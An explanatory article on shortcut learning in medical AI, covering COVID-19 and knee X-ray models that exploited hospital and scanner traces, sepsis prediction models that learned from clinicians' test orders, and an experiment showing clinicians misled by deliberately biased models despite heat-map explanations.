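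They built a similar dataset. The 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection assembled from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The negative ones came from ChestX-ray14, the much larger NIH collection used in the first chest-drain study. A network trained on these images did very well on held-back images but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

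The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data because the positive and negative images came from the same region. But a network trained on the Spanish images also did well on test images from the same dataset and poorly on the other dataset. The positive and negative images covered different periods, and the negative ones came from a single hospital while the positive ones came from several.

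DeGrave and colleagues also tested less worrying explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks did no better on outside data. Performance also did not improve when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, so the network had not failed merely because some infected patients had normal-looking lungs.

Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. The researchers edited the images to test whether these areas affected the predictions. In one pair of X-rays, swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another image multiplied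 the odds by about 700. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had such a large effect.

A radiologist can see a marker or shoulders on an X-ray, but each of these X-rays looked normal on its own. The fault was a difference between two collections, which doctors have no reason to compare when they read X-rays one patient at a time.

Like chest drains, some shortcuts may also have worked on the outside images. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well on those images as on images from the sources they were trained on. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. They want anyone who publishes a dataset to describe the patients, the hospitals and how the images were processed, so that experts can predict likely confounders.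 Clinicians could then use what they know about hospitals, even where looking at the images would not help.

### Beer, refried beans and knee X-rays

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling, of the American hospital group Dartmouth Health, trained a standard image network to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer, and did the same for refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study funded by the National Institutes of Health, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUROC as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

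The model probably predicted patients' drinking habits from signs of which clinical centre took the X-ray. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, had already shown that a network could identify the clinical centre of a knee X-ray in this study with over 95% accuracy. Patients' demographics and outcomes also differed between the centres, so their drinking habits may well have differed too.

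In an invented example, two centres each X-ray 1,000 people, of whom 60% avoid beer at one centre and 20% at the other. A model that recognised only the centre would have an AUROC of 0.71 for predicting who avoids beer, close to the real result.

The make of the machine can work in the same way, because it helps to identify the centre. The year of the X-ray can too, if the centres recruited different kinds of people at different times. The bones may also carry information about a patient's sex and age, which are both associated with drinking. But the researchers caution that a network's ability to learn a variable such as the year does not prove that it used the variable for another task.

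According to Dartmouth Health, the team had only marginal success in removing the influence of the equipment or the site, because the networks switched to other patterns.

It was implausible that knees reveal what people drink, so the team looked for another explanation. If they had trained the same network to predict whose arthritis would get worse, it could have used the same shortcuts, since outcomes also differed between the centres. But an AUROC of 0.73 would have looked like a modest discovery, and doctors could easily have explained it by, for example, early bone changes that radiologists overlook.

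This resembles the problem of false friends, except that nobody can name the feature, so people stop asking questions because the target is plausible. The discovery could also be real, but the AUROC would not show whether it was. Hill argues that researchers therefore need much stronger proof when they use such models to discover new patterns in medicine.

### Inferring a patient's race

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites a study in which neural networks predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image, although human experts could not see it in the images. A clinician who sees no sign of race in an image therefore cannot rule out that a model uses it.

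The finding means that a model could use race as a shortcut. If one group in the training data has more recorded pneumonia, perhaps because its members mostly attend a hospital with sicker patients, a pneumonia model could give everyone in that group a higher score. But the finding does not show that any particular diagnostic model does this, just as being able to predict the year of a knee X-ray does not show how the beer model worked.

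A model may perform worse for one group for reasons other than a shortcut, such as too few training images from that group. Brown, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, examined models in radiology and dermatology and found cases in which shortcuts did not cause the unfairness. Removing information about race or age from such a model would not fix the problem, and could do harm where the attribute is a cause of disease, as age often is.

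### Looking for the machine inside the model

When clinicians cannot see a signal, researchers can look for it in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an image before calculating a diagnosis. They keep the network fixed and train a small second model to predict the hospital or machine from those numbers. If the second model succeeds, the network has retained information about where the image came from.

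Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied this retained information and whether it affected the diagnosis. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves that the tissue produces when it absorbs the light. The team had calf images from 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. All the images came from one hospital department, which used two machines of the same model.

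The raw images had visible faults, such as streaks from broken sensors. The team corrected these as well as they could, but a network could still identify the machine with an AUROC of 1.0. A 3 by 3 millimetre patch, about 1% of the image, was enough for an AUROC of 0.98 when the network had all six wavelengths of light. The disease was much harder to recognise, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

They also measured how strongly the corrected images depended on different variables, on a scale from 0 to 1. The dependence was 0.189 for the machine, 0.103 for the patient's sex and 0.043 for the disease. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) had already identified sex as a shortcut in this kind of imaging.

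Bender and colleagues then selected training patients to vary how strongly the disease was associated with the machine. They measured the association with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is none and 1 or −1 when all the ill people were scanned on one machine and all the healthy people on the other. At 0.25, the network was already biased towards calling people ill on one machine and healthy on the other. If each machine scans half of the people and half of all the people are ill, a phi of 0.25 means that 62.5% are ill on one machine and 37.5% on the other. Two clinics could easily differ by that much. At 1 or −1, the network's answers depended entirely on the machine.

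When the training data had no such association, the network treated the two machines about equally, even though its early layers still held a lot of information about the machine. So if a second model can predict the hospital or a patient's race from a network's internal numbers, that is evidence of a possible shortcut but doesn't prove there is one. The information can still cause problems later. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on shortcut detection, warns that developers now build many medical tools on the same large pre-trained models, which can pass a shortcut on to all of them.

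Balancing the data worked here, but it meant leaving out patients, which is a serious drawback when there are only 295. The two machines were also different versions of the same model, so two machines of the same version might be harder to tell apart.

### Testing whether the diagnosis depends on the signal

The most direct test is to change the association and see whether performance changes with it. Bender and colleagues trained a network on data with a phi of −0.5 and tested it on patient groups with different associations. It did well where the association was as strong as in training or stronger, and its AUROC fell steadily as the association weakened and then reversed. The network trained on balanced data scored about the same throughout. Running this test doesn't require knowing what the machine's trace looks like, but the hospital must have recorded which machine scanned each patient.

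To test for shortcuts, Brown and colleagues train several versions of a network to predict both the diagnosis and a patient attribute such as age. The second task pushes each version to retain more or less information about the attribute. If the performance gap between younger and older patients grows as the network retains more information about age, the network is probably using age as a shortcut. If the gap stays the same, the cause is probably something else. This method is useful for attributes like age, which a model may have good medical reasons to use.

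Researchers can also test for shortcuts by covering part of the image. A model that still detects lung disease when the lungs are covered must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays with this kind of test, but no sign of them in the performance scores of models that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The paper cautions that a shortcut may still be there. If it lies in the same part of the eye as the disease, covering that part hides both, and a heat map cannot separate them either.

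Other tests examine the dataset before anyone builds a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If a model that responds only to sharpness can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, sharpness is available as a shortcut. Using these models, the researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is some evidence that clinical knowledge helps in assembling data, but the researchers could test only for shortcuts they had built a detector for.

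Any single detector can miss a spurious feature, so *SHORTKIT-ML* applies several kinds to the same internal representation. Agreement among them is more convincing than a single alarm if they work in different ways. But if they all rely on the same record of which scanner took each image, an error in that record could mislead them all, and if nobody recorded the scanner, they could all miss its signal.

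### When the best model on average is worse for most patients

Reporting results separately for each hospital would have exposed the inflated pneumonia score. But hidden stratification can also occur within one hospital, in groups that nobody thought to score separately.

Researchers have often found that models most accurate on familiar data are also most accurate on new data, and many took this to mean that spurious features do little harm in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested this with 1,800 networks that classified chest X-rays by whether they showed an abnormal finding. The networks were trained on four collections, and the team tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. The correlation between a network's accuracy on the four training collections and its accuracy on the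 fifth was 0.86.

The team then used an algorithm to search for a large set of X-rays on which this correlation was as low as possible. It found a set of 55,000, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Networks that did better on data like their training data tended to do worse on these X-rays.

An invented example with two models shows how both correlations can be true. Model 2 is the more accurate one at home, and a new hospital tests both on 1,000 patients:

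| Correct diagnoses at the new hospital | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (750 patients) | 600 (80%) | 570 (76%) |
| Smaller group (250 patients) | 125 (50%) | 200 (80%) |
| All patients | 725 (72.5%) | 770 (77%) |

Model 2 makes 75 more correct diagnoses in the smaller group and 30 fewer in the larger one, so it is better on average but worse for three quarters of the patients.

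An algorithm that searches tens of thousands of images might find such a set by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one group of networks and checked the result with others. They also tested random sets of images, which kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that networks most often got wrong, which had a correlation near zero. The selected X-rays were therefore not just the difficult ones. In a collection of tissue slides, the team found negative correlations on sets that made up about 25% of the images from one hospital and 40% from another.

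Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The chest X-ray result supports a weaker claim, because a correlation of −0.60 describes a trend across many networks. It does not show that the best network performed worst on those 55,000 X-rays or misdiagnosed most of those patients. The algorithm selected the X-rays to make the correlation negative, so they may not form a group that a doctor would recognise.

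Some of the affected patients had conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, or a heart or central chest area that looked enlarged. Networks that were better overall did worse on these groups. Salaudeen and colleagues could identify them because the collection lists such findings for each X-ray. If the patients had shared only a scanner setting that nobody had recorded, the algorithm could still have selected their images, but a radiologist might not have found what they had in common.

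## Sepsis models that learn from what clinicians already suspect

Patient records contain traces of doctors' and nurses' decisions that look like facts about the patient's body. Clinicians can see these traces, unlike those that hospitals and scanners leave in images. The best-studied example comes from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a lactate test and blood cultures, which show whether bacteria are growing in the blood. The lactate order is a false friend because it predicts that the patient will get worse, regardless of the test result.

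### How a worry becomes a predictor

Yang and colleagues work out when such an order carries information. They assume that it depends on the patient's future only through the staff's worry and the model's other inputs. For patients who are alike in those inputs:

gap in order rates = (order rate when staff are worried − order rate when they are not) × (share of deteriorating patients they worry about − share of other patients they worry about)

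The gap on the left is between patients who will deteriorate and patients who won't. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 ward patients will deteriorate. The staff worry about 70% of those 100 and 20% of the other 900, a difference of 0.5. They order a lactate test for 90% of the patients they worry about and 10% of the rest, a difference of 0.8. As a result, 66% of the deteriorating patients and 26% of the others have an order, so the gap is 0.4, which equals 0.8 × 0.5.

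A model whose only input was whether a test had been ordered would have an AUROC of 0.70. The staff's worry would score 0.75, so the model reproduces that worry slightly less accurately. Yang and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, the order gives no further information to someone who already knows the staff's assessment and the other inputs.

The signal also depends on how each hospital orders tests. If a second hospital ordered lactate for every patient with a fever, whether or not anyone suspected sepsis, an order there would indicate only that the patient had a fever.

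### When a test was ordered can matter more than its result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to study how well orders for 272 kinds of laboratory test predicted who would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests, having had the test was associated with survival after they accounted for age, sex and race. The timing of a test (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test) predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests they could compare.

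Patients with a normal white blood cell count taken at 4 am were less likely to survive (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally high count taken at 4 pm (91.4%). Doctors rarely order a blood count in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is ill. Part of the difference arises because early-morning tests are mostly done on inpatients, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

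Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models that each considered one test, so their result does not show that timing would predict better than a full set of laboratory values. They also object to treating timing patterns as noise, because the patterns carry information about patients.

Specialists can mistake such patterns for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rise and fall in the blood sugar of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed this pattern to the body clock, but later work showed that it came at least partly from staff testing sicker patients more often. Researchers had no reason to look at the testing schedule while the first explanation seemed sufficient, because blood sugar does vary over the day.

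Patients' decisions also affect what a model learns. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, looked at what predicted a later stroke diagnosis among emergency patients. Earlier strokes and heart disease did, as a doctor would expect, but so did accidental injuries, bowel cancer screening and sinusitis, which do not cause strokes. A stroke gets into the record only if the patient seeks care and a doctor investigates, and people who often seek care have more diagnoses and tests of all kinds in their records. A doctor would question sinusitis as a stroke predictor but accept heart disease, although some of its predictive weight could also come from how often patients seek care and are investigated.

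### Predicting outcomes from the hospital bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, asked how well a model could perform using the staff's actions alone. Yang and colleagues cite this analysis of about 42.9 million admissions. Its models used what 973 American hospitals had charged for on the first day, plus basic details about the patient and the admission. A bill lists a troponin test, which doctors use to look for a heart attack, but not its result. Someone who saw two troponin tests, an electrocardiogram and aspirin on a bill could still guess that the doctors suspected a heart attack.

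| Outcome | Charges model, AUROC | Best published model with full records, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

According to *Behind the paper*, a plain account of the study, the charges models had about 120 pieces of information per patient, while the full-record models had about 217,000. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model should beat the charges models before it is used to guide individual decisions.

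The comparison is rough, because the full-record models came from two other hospitals with different patients. It also doesn't show that most of the accuracy came from clinicians' suspicion. Models given only demographic, hospital and admission details captured most of the signal, and a first-day bill contains many routine items. But a model with an AUROC of 0.89 for predicting deaths may have very little information about the patient's physiology, and the AUROC would not reveal this.

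### The Epic Sepsis Model

The American patient-records software company Epic Systems released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It uses a form of logistic regression to score each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63. The review's pooled AUROC for external tests is 0.65.

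Epic and the Michigan team differed on which patients had sepsis and when it began, so the gap between their figures does not by itself show that the model relied on clinicians' suspicion. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the role of suspicion more directly. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis, and assigned each patient the highest score the model had produced up to a chosen moment. They then moved that moment earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first order for lactate, blood cultures, antibiotics or intravenous fluids, which they treated as the first sign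 that staff were planning treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The first order was most often for lactate.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment planning | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

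About 4.9% of all patients developed sepsis, so the 5% in the last row means that a flagged patient was about as likely to develop sepsis as the average patient.

The AUROC also varied with the type of order. It was 0.61 for scores before any fluids were ordered but 0.53 for scores before blood cultures, which doctors tend to order when their suspicion is strong. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

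A doctor would probably have questioned the model's use of antibiotics as an input, because a patient on antibiotics is already being treated for an infection. Lactate would have been much harder to object to.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar lack of early warning, with a median warning time of 0 minutes across 145,885 visits.

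### Why the fall does not measure the clinicians' contribution

Yang and colleagues warn against treating the 0.15 difference between 0.62 and 0.47 as the contribution of clinicians' suspicion, because cutting off predictions also changes the mix of patients and readings in the test.

Suppose a model uses only temperature and pulse. Of the septic patients, 80% are obviously ill, and the model ranks them above healthy patients 90% of the time. The other 20% have subtle signs, and the model ranks them above healthy patients 60% of the time. The overall AUROC is 0.84. Staff order tests for the obviously ill patients on arrival, before the model has produced a score, so an evaluation limited to scores produced before tests were ordered includes only the subtle cases. The AUROC then falls to 0.60, even though the model did not use clinicians' judgement.

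Kamran and colleagues reduced this problem by including only patients who had a score before the first order. But the scores they kept were based on less information. Septic patients' records held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the time of the first order, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria.

To separate the effect of using clinicians' orders from the effect of predicting earlier, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. The Epic model's larger loss fits the idea that it relied on orders, but much of the fall seems to come from having to predict earlier. The comparison model's inputs also reflected some clinical judgement, since a worried nurse may check a patient's pulse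 more often.

Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the AUROC. The paper gives order times only for septic patients, so the researchers probably counted the other patients' scores over their whole stay, a median of 86 hours. The median time to sepsis was 5 hours. If a model produced one random score an hour, the highest of 5 scores would beat the highest of 86 only about 5% of the time. Real scores are much steadier than that, but a longer stay still gives a patient more chances of a high one. This could help explain how an AUROC can drop below 0.5, and why 0.47 does not mean the model was worse than guessing at any particular moment.

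None of this makes the model useful as an early warning. The comparison model also did little better than guessing before the first order, so the data available at that stage may have contained little predictive information.

### The updated model

In 2022 Epic released a second version that uses many small decision trees. Each hospital retrains it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and admissions at four American health systems. They also applied a restriction like Kamran's, using the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the cut-off.

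| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before the first order | Median warning before the first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The warning times apply only to the septic patients whom the model flagged, who made up 60% of all septic patients at the threshold used. The updated model does more than repeat orders for these tests. It also beat the original at every site, including on scores from before the first order.

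But the two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because the second included emergency visits, many of them short. Half of the patients without sepsis at Emory and MetroHealth stayed less than about five hours. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in the second study, so part of the improvement over the Michigan results comes from an easier test. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* shows how much the scoring method can matter. The updated model had an AUROC of 0.86 when the researchers evaluated it by patient and 0.62 when they evaluated it by individual prediction.

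Staff were also receiving the updated model's alerts during Wong's study. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which would help the patient qualify as septic and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found no significant change in the hospitals' sepsis rates.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the updated model without alerts on 198,494 visits and admissions in another health system. The AUROC was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis that the model was trained on. It did not fall when the team kept only scores from before the orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order.

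According to the paper's discussion, performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which does not fit the lactate result. But the lactate result is not good evidence that the model relies on clinicians' suspicion. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure, which summarises what share of flagged patients are ill, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. It tends to rise when the disease is more common among the test patients.

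The most likely explanation is that the mix of patients changed. If the analysis kept mainly people who eventually had a lactate test, more of them would have had sepsis, and those with sepsis would have been harder to distinguish from those without it. In the same study, 10% of patients admitted from the emergency department had sepsis, compared with 2.9% overall, and the AUROC for this group was also 0.75, even without a cut-off.

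### Suspicion in the definition of sepsis

Removing orders from a model's inputs would not remove clinicians' judgement from the data, because that judgement also helps determine which patients are labelled as having sepsis. Researchers mostly use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires failing organs and a suspected infection. In a database, "suspected infection" usually means that somebody took a culture and gave antibiotics. As Wong and colleagues point out, their study could therefore include only sepsis that staff eventually treated. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed counts as not having had it, so a model's alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. Even tests of early warning can only show that a model flagged sepsis sooner than staff who would have noticed it later anyway.

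In *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling using consensus definitions*, Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) show what happens when a model's inputs include part of the definition of sepsis. They used records from 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim and the same kind of additive model that Caruana's team used for pneumonia. Given white cell counts, sodium and other measurements, the model explained 6% of the variation in the sepsis label. When they added "suspected infection", it explained 98%, and the curves for all the other features went flat. Nearly every patient with a suspected infection in this unit also had failing organs, so the suspicion alone almost reproduced the label.

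A score this high should make developers suspicious. But a model given the culture order and not the antibiotics would also get part of the answer, and its AUROC might be good without being high enough to raise suspicion.

The definition also places the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A model could therefore predict the label several hours ahead and still alert clinicians later than they would have wanted to act.

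### One patient's timeline

Yang and colleagues propose a way to test whether a model flags a patient before the staff become worried. Nobody can observe when a doctor first becomes worried, so developers must choose a recorded event to stand in for that moment before they begin the analysis. This event, which the paper calls a recognition proxy, could be a note that mentions suspicion, an order for a test, the start of treatment or a diagnostic code.

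Take an invented patient on a surgical ward:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:40 | A nurse writes that the patient "looks unwell, will keep an eye on her" |
| 06:00 | A doctor orders lactate and blood cultures |
| 06:15 | The model reads the order and raises an alert |
| 06:50 | The lactate result arrives |
| 07:30 | The patient gets antibiotics |
| 10:00 | The patient meets the criteria for sepsis |

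A developer could truthfully report that the alert came 3 hours and 45 minutes before sepsis. Yang and colleagues split this lead time into two parts:

criteria − alert = (proxy − alert) + (criteria − proxy)

With the lactate order as the proxy for suspicion, the two parts of the lead time are −15 minutes and 4 hours. The alert came 15 minutes after the doctor ordered the lactate test, so the staff already suspected sepsis throughout the apparent warning time. The paper proves that a model can have a perfect AUROC and a long lead time over the recorded event even if every alert comes after the proxy.

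The timeline also shows how this problem differs from data leakage. If the database filed the lactate result under 06:00, when the doctor ordered the test, a careless evaluation would let the model use the result at 06:15, although nobody had it until 06:50. Developers can fix this leakage by reconstructing what was in the record at each moment. The order was already in the record at 06:15, so the model may use it. But to claim that the model can warn staff before they suspect anything, developers must evaluate predictions it makes before the doctor places the order.

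Whether the alert counts as early depends on the proxy used for clinicians' suspicion. The same alert came 75 minutes before the antibiotics at 07:30 but 35 minutes after the nurse's note. Yang and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat the analysis with several plausible proxies. Clinicians' knowledge is useful here because a lactate order isn't evidence of suspicion if the ward's protocol requires one for every patient. Even the earliest proxy may miss a concern that nobody wrote down.

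A stronger claim is that a model detected a change that was already visible before staff acted on it. According to the paper, this claim needs an independent judgement of when the change became visible. One way to get this is to show experienced clinicians the record as it stood at each hour, without the later course, the outcome or the model's output, and to include patients who stayed well. Suppose the reviewers see nothing wrong in this patient's record at 04:00 but do at 05:00. An alert at 03:00 would then be a prediction of something not yet visible. An alert at 05:20 would be evidence that the model had detected the change 40 minutes before the order. An alert at 04:30 could be either, because the reviewers saw the record only at hourly intervals.

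The paper proposes this approach but analyses no patient data. Reviewing records hour by hour would take a lot of clinicians' time, and reviewers may disagree about when a patient began to look ill. Some developers already do a simpler part of the work. For example, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* identifies testing prompted by suspicion as a source of bias and measures how much the pattern of testing contributes to the model's predictions.

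### Can a model that repeats suspicion still be useful?

A model that learns from clinicians' actions can be useful to people who don't know what those clinicians think. A nurse who covers several wards at night can't read every record, and a score that combines twenty colleagues' concerns into one list could show where to go first. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call such a model "still valuable", and Yang and colleagues accept its use for ranking patients once an investigation has begun. Wong and colleagues suggest that the updated Epic model could help staff decide whom to put on a sepsis watchlist. Staff would need to assess four to eight alerts for each true case over a whole stay, or 21 to 35 for each case of sepsis within the next 12 hours.

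But developers would have to test the model for that purpose, on patients already under investigation. In the invented ward, 300 patients have a lactate order, and 66 of them will deteriorate. The presence of an order gave an AUROC of 0.70 across the ward, but it cannot rank these 300 patients because they all have an order. A model for this group needs the lactate result or other information about the patient's condition. The original Epic model's AUROC of 0.87 over whole stays is therefore weak evidence of how well it would rank patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

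Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic responded to the Michigan study by saying that other organisations, which used the model differently, had published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. A model could help even if doctors already suspected sepsis, for example by reminding a busy team to give the antibiotics it had already discussed. But according to Dutta and colleagues, only one study has found a possible improvement in outcomes with the Epic model. In that study, the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after the hospital introduced alerts. The study compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis by billing codes, so the odds may have fallen because staff were looking harder for sepsis and found more mild cases.

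A score based on suspicion can also mislead the doctor whose suspicion raised it. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. The model may still give a high risk score because the test was ordered. The doctor, who doesn't know why the score is high, may then order more tests to find out, and each order could raise the score again.

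The opposite error is more dangerous. If nobody is worried about a septic patient, the record contains no orders, and a model that depends on them will give a low score. Yang and colleagues warn that this may happen most in hospitals with few staff or little experience of sepsis, which would have the most reason to buy such a model.

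## The experiment that gave 457 clinicians a biased model

A doctor who gets a sepsis alert on a ward has to judge it while also diagnosing the patient. The clinicians who reviewed the intensive-care model had an easier job because they had only the model to think about. Regulators still hope doctors will catch a model's faults during treatment. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

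In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this hope in an experiment published in *JAMA*. They gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models and showed half of them heat maps that exposed the bias. The clinicians' diagnoses became much less accurate, and the heat maps made little difference.

### Nine patients with respiratory failure

The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. In an online survey, each read nine short case descriptions (vignettes) of real patients whose lungs were suddenly failing. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician then made a separate judgement about whether the patient had each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. Accuracy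 was the share of these judgements that were correct.

The Hospitalist reports that the first two vignettes came without AI, to measure how well the clinicians did alone. The next six came with predictions, some from a standard model and others from a biased one. The last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

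One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented it as a pneumonia model. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. On one X-ray that the university published, the heat map highlights the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae. Some clinicians wrongly diagnosed that patient with pneumonia.

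AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results:

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The clinicians made about 27 mistakes per 100 judgements on their own and 38 with the biased model. Those who also saw heat maps made 36. The difference of about two mistakes was not statistically significant, so the heat maps may have helped slightly or not at all.

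The clinicians lost accuracy mainly because their specificity fell: they diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. They had the examination findings and laboratory results, and had usually judged such information correctly without the model. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. An editorial published with the study, which AuntMinnie quotes, warns that time pressure in hospitals would probably make such errors worse.

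### Why the heat maps did not help

The researchers had expected the clinicians to notice the fault. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased model's heat maps were "completely focused on areas of the chest X-rays unrelated to the clinical condition".

To use such a heat map, a clinician must know that the colours mark what the model relied on, see that bones have no bearing on pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction is worthless, not just that the map is imprecise. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Someone unaware of this kind of fault could easily dismiss a strange heat map as a technical quirk.

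The heat maps also did not show age as a factor. But a list of weighted variables with "age" at the top might have misled the clinicians even more, because pneumonia is common in old people and a doctor would expect age to matter. That makes age close to a false friend here, whereas the highlighted bones at least gave the clinicians something odd to notice.

The experiment has several limits. On a ward, clinicians have less time, but they can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, which might protect them from a bad prediction. The participants, whose median age was 34, were younger than the average hospital clinician. The researchers made the bias strong on purpose, so the loss of 11.3 points is not an estimate of the harm that real products do. Accuracy doesn't show how many clinicians noticed something wrong and followed the model anyway. The experiment tested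 only heat maps, and only on clinicians who treat patients, whereas radiologists might have read the maps better.

### Wolves in the snow

People do better when asked directly what a model relies on. In a 2016 experiment, researchers used 20 photographs to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, choosing them so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to label a picture "wolf" whenever it had snow or a light background at the bottom.

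The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The classifier misidentified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with explanations that showed only the parts of each picture that had most influenced the classifier's answer, and answered the same questions.

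| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

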